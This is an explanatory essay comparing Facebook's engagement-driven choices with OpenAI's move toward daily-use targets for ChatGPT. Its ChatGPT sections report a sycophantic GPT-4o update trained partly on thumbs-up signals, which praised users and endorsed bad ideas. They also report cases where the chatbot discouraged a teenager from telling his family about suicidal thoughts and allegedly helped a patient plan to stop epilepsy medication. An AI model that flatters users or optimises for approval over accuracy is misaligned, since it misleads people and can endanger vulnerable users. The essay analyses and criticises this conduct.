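# Are AI companies repeating social media's engagement mistakes? The argument of the employees who left

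## What went wrong at Facebook, and what "engagement" means

In February 2026 the economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the week it began testing ads in the chatbot. She had been a researcher there for two years, and she gave her reasons in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. She wrote that Facebook had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, but that both promises eroded under an advertising business that rewarded engagement above all else. She feared that OpenAI was going the same way. OpenAI has promised that its ads will be clearly labeled, appear below ChatGPT's answers and not influence them. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow those rules but doubted that later ones would. Whether the comparison is fair depends first on what Facebook did.

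### How attention becomes revenue

Engagement means how much people use a product, measured by behaviour such as whether they come back, keep scrolling, click, comment or share. Companies track it with several numbers that are easy to confuse. Daily active users is the number of different people who use a product on a given day, so someone who opens an app for ten seconds counts the same as someone who stays for three hours. Time spent is the number of minutes people use it. Either number can rise while the other falls. The definition of an active user can also be disputed. In 2012, DW reported, critics complained that Facebook could count people as "active" who had not visited facebook.com.

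Companies use these numbers to decide what to build, usually through A/B tests. A company gives one random group the current version of the product and another group a changed version, then compares what the two groups do. If people who get a new notification come back more often, for example, the company keeps it. These tests are good at detecting small changes in behaviour, but they can't detect regret unless the company also asks people how they feel about the time they spent.

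Facebook's feed applies the same logic to each post. For every post it could show a given person, the software estimates the chance that this person will like it, share it or comment on it. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top. Ads appear between the posts, and advertisers bid for the places. Roughly, then:

ad revenue per day = people × minutes per person × ads per minute × price per ad

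As a made-up example, if a million people each spend 30 minutes on a platform and see an ad every two minutes, they see 15 million ads. At one cent each, those ads bring in $150,000. Three more minutes per person bring in another $15,000, with no new users or advertisers. Personal data also raises revenue, because advertisers pay more when the company is better at picking out likely buyers.

People who talk about Facebook's "mistake" can mean any of four things:

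- choosing products and rankings by engagement metrics;
- earning money from advertising that rewards those metrics;
- weakening privacy promises on which users had relied;
- removing users' say over policy.

A company can do one of these without the others. For example, a subscription service may well choose its features by engagement, because people who stop using it tend to stop paying. Hitzig's essay attributes all four to advertising. The evidence for the four charges is mostly good, but the evidence that advertising is the cause is patchier, and it is weakest for the users' vote.

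### The votes, 2009 to 2012

Facebook held its first user vote in April 2009, on new governing documents for the site. The result would bind the company only if 30 per cent of its roughly 200 million users voted. Turnout was 0.32 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), and about three quarters of voters preferred the new documents. Facebook waived the threshold and accepted the result. Its general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would consider lowering the threshold for future votes, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. Some researchers were already calling the vote "democracy theatre", a phrase quoted in ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, because they thought it was meant to ward off criticism.

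Facebook held its second vote in June 2012, and the threshold was still 30 per cent. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* reports that 342,632 people out of 900 million voted, or 0.04 per cent.

In December 2012 Facebook asked users to approve changes that included ending user votes. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reports that 589,141 users voted to keep the existing documents and 79,731 voted for the changes, or 88 per cent against. Turnout was just under 0.07 per cent, far short of the about 300 million voters needed for a binding result, and Facebook ended voting. Its stated reason, quoted in AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012), was that the system had "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit group, had urged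 users to vote no and objected that the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*.

So users did lose a power that Facebook had promised them, but it was a weak one. Even the best turnout of the three votes was less than one-ninetieth of the threshold. In 2009 the company honoured a result it liked although too few people had voted, and in December 2012 the low turnout allowed it to set aside a result it did not like. There is circumstantial evidence that advertising drove this decision. Facebook had gone public that May, and AFP noted that its share price then fell partly over worries about advertising growth. The same package of changes would let Facebook combine its users' data with Instagram's, which is useful for selling targeted ads. But a company with a billion users might have abandoned votes with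 0.07 per cent turnout under any business model.

### The privacy promises

The case on privacy is much stronger. In December 2009 Facebook changed its site so that some information users may have set as private, such as their list of friends, became public, without warning them or asking for their approval. This was one item in an eight-count complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. The FTC (2011) also charged that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to, and that the "Friends Only" setting did not keep information from outside apps that a user's friends had installed. The complaint gives the example of a birthday reminder app that, once one person installs it, can read the birthdays of friends who have not agreed to share them (FTC, 2012).

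Hitzig writes that the FTC "found" that the privacy changes had done the opposite of what Facebook advertised. That word is too strong for 2011, when the FTC issued a complaint. The agency does so when it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, and according to its own release, a complaint is not a finding. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law, but it had to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and submit to independent privacy audits for 20 years. The FTC (2012) made these terms final in August of that year, four months before the last vote.

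A personality quiz app on Facebook harvested data from as many as 87 million profiles, and the data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FTC (2019) then charged Facebook with violating the 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

A court finding came only in 2026, in a suit by the state of New Mexico. On 25 September a jury decided that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, as *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.) The statements at issue included a 2010 newspaper article in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told users that they had control over how their information was shared. In October Judge Francis Mathew ordered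 Meta to pay $25 billion. "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their data. This was false," he wrote, as quoted in AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*, the judge relied on internal messages, including one in which Zuckerberg suggested giving users a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it".

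Meta says it will appeal, arguing that it does not sell user data and that New Mexico never proved that any consumer was misled. The sum may well shrink. Still, the judge's ruling supports Hitzig on this charge better than the source she cited. This charge is also more closely tied to advertising than the one about the votes, since the 2011 complaint dealt directly with data that reached advertisers, and the judge wrote that the wrongdoing went to the heart of Facebook's core business practices.

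### The 2018 ranking change and the Haugen documents

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between friends and family, over passively consumed videos and articles. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Soon afterwards he told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had already cut time spent by about 50 million hours a day. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Facebook's mistake was simply to maximise time spent.

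Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who copied internal documents before she left in 2021, gave them to regulators and The Wall Street Journal, and testified to the US Senate that October. Commentators now compare departing AI employees with her. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, used the documents to reconstruct the weights. A like earned a post one point, a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment thirty. In an invented example, a holiday photograph with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a long comment scores 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. A political provocation with only a 5 per cent chance of a like but a 2 per cent chance of a long comment scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65, so it ranks higher. Because people write long comments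 when they are annoyed, these weights could favour posts that caused anger without anyone at Facebook intending it.

Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and they reported that political parties in Europe had changed what they published. One party's staff estimated that the new ranking had shifted their posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. In 2020 Facebook removed part of the boost for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to apply that fix more widely if it meant a material loss in the "meaningful social interactions" metric. The company replied publicly that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions.

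That memo is probably the best evidence for the charge about engagement metrics. Staff had identified a harm and a remedy, but the remedy would have hurt the metric they were supposed to improve. The memo is weaker evidence about advertising, because the documents describe a company protecting engagement. That it did so to protect ad revenue is an inference, though a small one, since the company earns nearly all its money from ads.

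Outsiders can rarely check such decisions. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Luca Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, lists some of the obstacles. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ad targeting, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to monitor public posts.

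### Does engagement show what people want?

The usual defence of engagement metrics is that people's behaviour shows what they want more reliably than their words do. If people say they want documentaries but watch celebrity gossip, the argument goes, a company that gives them gossip is respecting their choice. Two studies tested this in different ways.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered one random group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower, which suggests that the earlier use had been partly habit. Another random group got no money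 but could set daily limits on their own apps, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. People who were already spending as much time as they wanted would have had no use for such limits. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, which implies that people would endorse most of their use. The exact share depends on the model, though the demand for limits does not. The experiment also took place in the spring of 2020, when many people were stuck at home.

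Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the top tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person and the newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, which were not shown in the feed's order. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the chronological ones. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the algorithm's picks and 38 per cent of the chronological ones. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across tweets of all kinds, but they did not prefer its political picks. Engagement ranking failed where people reacted to tweets they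 did not want to see. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, run with Meta, that switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent less time on the platforms, which confirms that the usual ranking raised engagement, but their political polarisation did not measurably change.

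### Harm, and the courts

Parents and prosecutors worry most about harm to teenagers' mental health, which researchers still disagree about. Haugen's documents included a 2019 slide with the claim that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such issues, and that on most other questions, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both accounts rely on teenagers' self-reports, which cannot establish cause.

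*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used a better method for isolating cause. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so the study compared students' mental health at colleges that had it with students' mental health at colleges that did not yet. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a small but real average effect. This expansion came before Facebook had a news feed, so engagement ranking did not cause the harm, and social comparison is a likelier cause. A feed ranked for engagement could make social comparison worse, but the study did not test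 that.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. Her lawyers challenged the design of the apps rather than the content of posts. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), this was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products. Jurors saw Meta's internal documents about attracting and keeping young users. One, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), read: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram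 as to competing apps, a measure of engagement among children below Instagram's minimum age of 13.

Meta said that no one can link teenage mental health to a single app, and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. New Mexico won a separate child-safety case against Meta, with penalties and payments of $942 million.

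Since then the companies have mostly settled. A federal trial of claims by state attorneys general opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August and ended eight days later, when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to nearly every state. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal needed court approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit* puts the guaranteed part at $12.7 billion; the rest depends partly on whether TikTok and YouTube accept similar changes. The terms require Meta to curb engagement features for American teenagers, but not for adults, through default daily time limits of two hours, hidden "like" counts and the option of a feed without personalised recommendations. The payment is modest compared with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, a comparison made in Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*.

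The second Los Angeles trial was also called off after the companies settled with the two teenage plaintiffs. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled first, and Snap, which makes Snapchat, followed on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies as well, and another district's case was still awaiting trial in federal court in mid-November (Atkins, *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*, 2026).

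As of December 2026, the Los Angeles plaintiffs have one jury verdict on addictive design, which is under appeal. Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 personal injury cases pending in state and federal courts. On 13 November, the plaintiffs' lawyers in the federal cases asked the judge to punish Meta, alleging that it had used lawyer-client privilege to hide documents about its effects on young users. According to Takvim's *Çocuk "bağımlılığı" davalarında Meta'ya delil gizleme suçlaması* (2026), they allege that Meta wrongly withheld or blacked out about 93 per cent of the documents that have since had a second review.

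## How daily use became a measure of success for ChatGPT, 2020 to 2025

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation, and for years its staff judged a new system by whether it impressed people. By the end of 2025, before ChatGPT carried any advertisements, its managers had a target for how many people should use it each day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives the most detailed account of the years between. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval. Others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, and several of the most damaging details depend on their word.

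### The argument over Replika

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional dependence before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company let outside developers build products on its language model. One was Replika, an app in which people create a chatbot friend. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual conversations were common. The app boomed during the pandemic. Steven Adler, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings.

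Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of its answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees then debated in memos and on Slack whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while their opponents said that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The opponents' argument resembles the usual defence of engagement metrics, that people's choices show what they want.

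OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger has since said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking with hindsight, but the debate shows that staff had discussed the risk years before ChatGPT's troubles. The new rule dealt with sexual content, but people can become dependent on a chatbot without any. Replika also charged its users, so their attachment was worth money to the company even without advertisers.

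### From demonstrations to daily users

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money. He had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, and within months he was part of the team that released ChatGPT. He told the Times on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues were puzzled, and he remembered their reaction as "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?"

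By April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important yardstick for Turley's team. In public OpenAI usually cites weekly users, of whom it claimed 500 million that April and more than 800 million by the autumn. Inside the company, staff also watched daily active users. The two numbers are linked:

average daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

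If 700 million people each use a chatbot on three days a week, it has 300 million users on an average day. The company can raise the daily figure by 5 per cent, to 315 million, either by finding 35 million more people with the same habits or by getting existing users to come on 3.15 days a week. Nobody has to chat for longer in either case. So a company can work hard to make its product a daily habit and still truthfully say that it does not pursue time spent.

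### How approval turns into flattery

A company can use usage figures to see which version of a chatbot people return to. It can also use signals from users, such as a thumbs-up, to train the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of reply more likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec) and whether users like it.

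The result depends on the weights. In the simplest case there are two signals, one for quality and one for user approval, and *w* is the weight on approval:

score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

A user might want to put all their savings into a poor business idea. Suppose a frank reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has a weight *w* of 0.2 and quality has the rest, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If *w* is 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. The order flips when *w* passes about 0.43. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. Training also repeats the comparison over many prompts, so users' mild preference for praise can lead the model to flatter them constantly. And people click the thumbs-up when they read the advice, before they find out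 what harm it does them.

OpenAI had relied on signals of users' preferences well before they caused it public trouble, according to the Wall Street Journal. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) traced the practice to GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two replies and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on signals drawn from their choices. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Low (2025) reposted the article's text, including this account, in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

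Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way barely improved on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question and pick the one they like. They also raised the number of daily users. One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the increase was "like a 'wow' bump" rather than a small, statistically significant one. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

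The Journal's accounts of the name LUPO, the "wow" bump and the warnings all come from unnamed sources. But OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and uses side-by-side preferences to test new versions. If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI had learned by about 2024 that training a chatbot to be liked also made people come back.

### The update called HH

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI prepared another update to GPT-4o. Engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

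HH still had to pass a "vibe check", OpenAI's informal term for having experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it feels. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. The model prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The managers released HH despite the team's concerns.

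OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

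OpenAI published two explanations within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account, on 2 May, said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In terms of the example above, *w* had become too large. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights.

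OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those a model had to pass before release, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic, the maker of the rival chatbot Claude, had developed such a test in 2022. The A/B test could not make up for the missing one, because it partly measured what training had just rewarded. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the results it examines in these trials, and a model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will tend to do well on them. Return visits also favoured HH. The tests of intelligence and safety did not depend on pleasing users, but they were not designed to detect flattery. The vibe check could detect a change in tone, and it was the test that HH had trouble with.

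OpenAI and the Times's sources disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style, though some had said the model "felt" slightly off. The employees described a Slack channel on the subject, which suggests a clearer warning. Both accounts agree that OpenAI's managers had favourable numbers from users and an uneasy feeling from experts, and that they acted on the numbers, a decision the company has called "the wrong call".

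The episode resembles Facebook's 2018 ranking change in its mechanism. That change gave heavy weight to an engagement signal and led to more angry posts than Facebook had intended. OpenAI responded differently from Facebook, withdrawing the update within days, explaining it publicly and promising to block future launches over problems with a model's personality even when A/B tests looked good.

### Back to GG

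OpenAI restored the late-March update, which staff called GG, and publicly described it as having "more balanced" behaviour. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too "sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone further back, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not want to lose the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. So GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people a day. Going back to GG removed only the sycophancy that April's update had added. If user preferences had been shaping GPT-4o since 2024, it is not surprising that some remained.

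Altman and other executives had received strange emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some had used it for many hours a day. Journalists look for such cases, so the number doesn't measure how common they are. Nor is it clear how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI didn't know either, because it counted how many people came back every day but had very little information about the state they were in. At the time, its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress.

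A joint study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, published that March, had linked the heaviest use to the worst outcomes. OpenAI's safety researchers then suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI did not act on the suggestion for months.

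### What OpenAI said it was optimising for

OpenAI introduced the break reminders on 4 August 2025 and announced them in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), its clearest statement on engagement. The company said that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it wrote. It also said in the post that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It argued that people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe for the long term. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, later gave the Times much the same account. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement".

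There are good reasons to measure how often people return. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a lab result in two minutes, closes the app and comes back a week later with another question is being well served. Counting minutes would treat that visit as a failure, so counting returns is a better way to measure its success. People also tend to give up on tools that don't work. For a business that depends on subscriptions, whether customers return is about the most obvious thing to measure.

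According to the Times's four sources, people who had HH were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI judged that version bad enough to withdraw after a weekend, yet it had done well on the measure that the company would offer in August as a sign of usefulness. People return to a chatbot because it helped them, but also because it flatters them, because they are lonely, or out of habit, and a count of return visits doesn't distinguish between these reasons. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people continued to use social media less after the payments for cutting down had stopped, which gives some reason to think that habit plays a part. To tell the reasons apart, a company would have to ask people later whether their visits had been worthwhile, or look at how they were faring. OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term, but gave no details.

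That same month OpenAI released GPT-5 as the new default. The company called it "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and the new model pushed back more against delusional ideas. Many users hated it. One told Altman in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Customers, some of them paying, were demanding the more flattering product, and such demand can push a company towards sycophancy even without advertisers.

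OpenAI did not simply give way. It said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which follow safety rules more consistently, whichever model the user had chosen. In September, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching them away from GPT-4o in the middle of emotional conversations, and they protested again. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Turley answered that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI was annoying some of its most attached users for the sake of safety, which a company that cared only about return visits would be unlikely to do.

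### October 2025: a growth target and a count of users in distress

By mid-October Altman was saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax its restrictions. Users could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The company also planned to let adults have erotic conversations, which would end the ban that followed the Replika dispute.

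In the same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The Journal separately reported a "code orange" that October about speeding up ChatGPT's growth, and an earlier one, in the spring, about sycophancy, the chatbot's tendency to please users too much.

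A better product could honestly attract 5 per cent more daily users, so the target is not sinister in itself. Turley's diagnosis stands out because, if the employees reported it correctly, the head of ChatGPT had told the whole company that its safer model was weaker on engagement. Facebook's leadership faced a similar conflict in 2020, when Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend a fix if it reduced the metric too much. There is no comparable memo from OpenAI in which an executive rejects a safety measure because of the 5 per cent goal, and the company announced further safety work before the end of the month.

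In that announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated what shares of users show signs of distress in a given week. The last column applies those shares to 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
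| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are rough. Some people fall into more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. Rare conditions are also hard to count, and OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially. If 500 people in every million show signs of psychosis, a detection system that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 others will report 700 in a million, or 0.07 per cent. It will miss a fifth of the real cases, and nearly half of the people it flags will show no such signs.

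The figures also do not show how ChatGPT affected anyone. People with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use chatbots as they use other products, and a count of their conversations cannot separate those whom the chatbot made worse from those whom it helped or left unchanged. OpenAI's researchers also drew their sample after the release of GPT-5, so the 0.07 per cent does not measure how many people were in trouble during the spring and summer of 2025. The figures do show that ChatGPT is big enough for a fault affecting one user in a thousand to reach hundreds of thousands of people.

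The safety improvements look real, with some reservations. OpenAI estimated that it had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 per cent both in conversations about mental health emergencies and in those about self-harm and suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those showing emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on hard cases found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the updated model met the guidelines in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had picked cases that models tend to fail, but 27 per cent is still a poor score for a model it had presented in August as an improvement.

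Outsiders mostly agreed that GPT-5 was an improvement, but the two weaknesses they found concern the people who use ChatGPT most. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but poor at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked on the earlier study also found GPT-5 much improved, except in how it responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

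### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide. ChatGPT suggested a crisis line several times but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It denies responsibility for his death and, in a legal response quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product.

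More families sued that November, and several accused OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety when it designed GPT-4o. In early 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 California cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all of the cases concern a death. Of the eight described in the plaintiffs' motion, five included wrongful-death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o was a defective product, the same approach lawyers used to win the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube.

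OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If ChatGPT had the "hundreds of millions" of daily users reported by the Times, the number would be several times higher.

OpenAI has continued to face new lawsuits. In one from October 2026, the parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported that the case joins the coordinated claims and that OpenAI had not yet answered it in court. Eight states also sued on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable, engaging design leads people to trust it when they shouldn't. No court had upheld the states' claims when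 Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported them. OpenAI said that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

### "Better use of user signals"

On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". Google's new Gemini 3 model had overtaken OpenAI's on LM Arena, and he told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. In his memo, he called for doing this through "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. OpenAI had blamed this family of methods in part for HH. The Journal reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of the risks and could now have the benefits. He also wanted more personalisation, in which ChatGPT draws on earlier conversations and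 facts about the user, although some doctors suspect it made some people's problems worse.

OpenAI answered that it balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm without being too agreeable. It had also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. That may be true, and by then OpenAI had the sycophancy tests it had lacked in April. Only people inside the company can check how heavily it now weights user approval. The code red was less unusual than the headlines suggested. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI had declared several before to focus staff on a single goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

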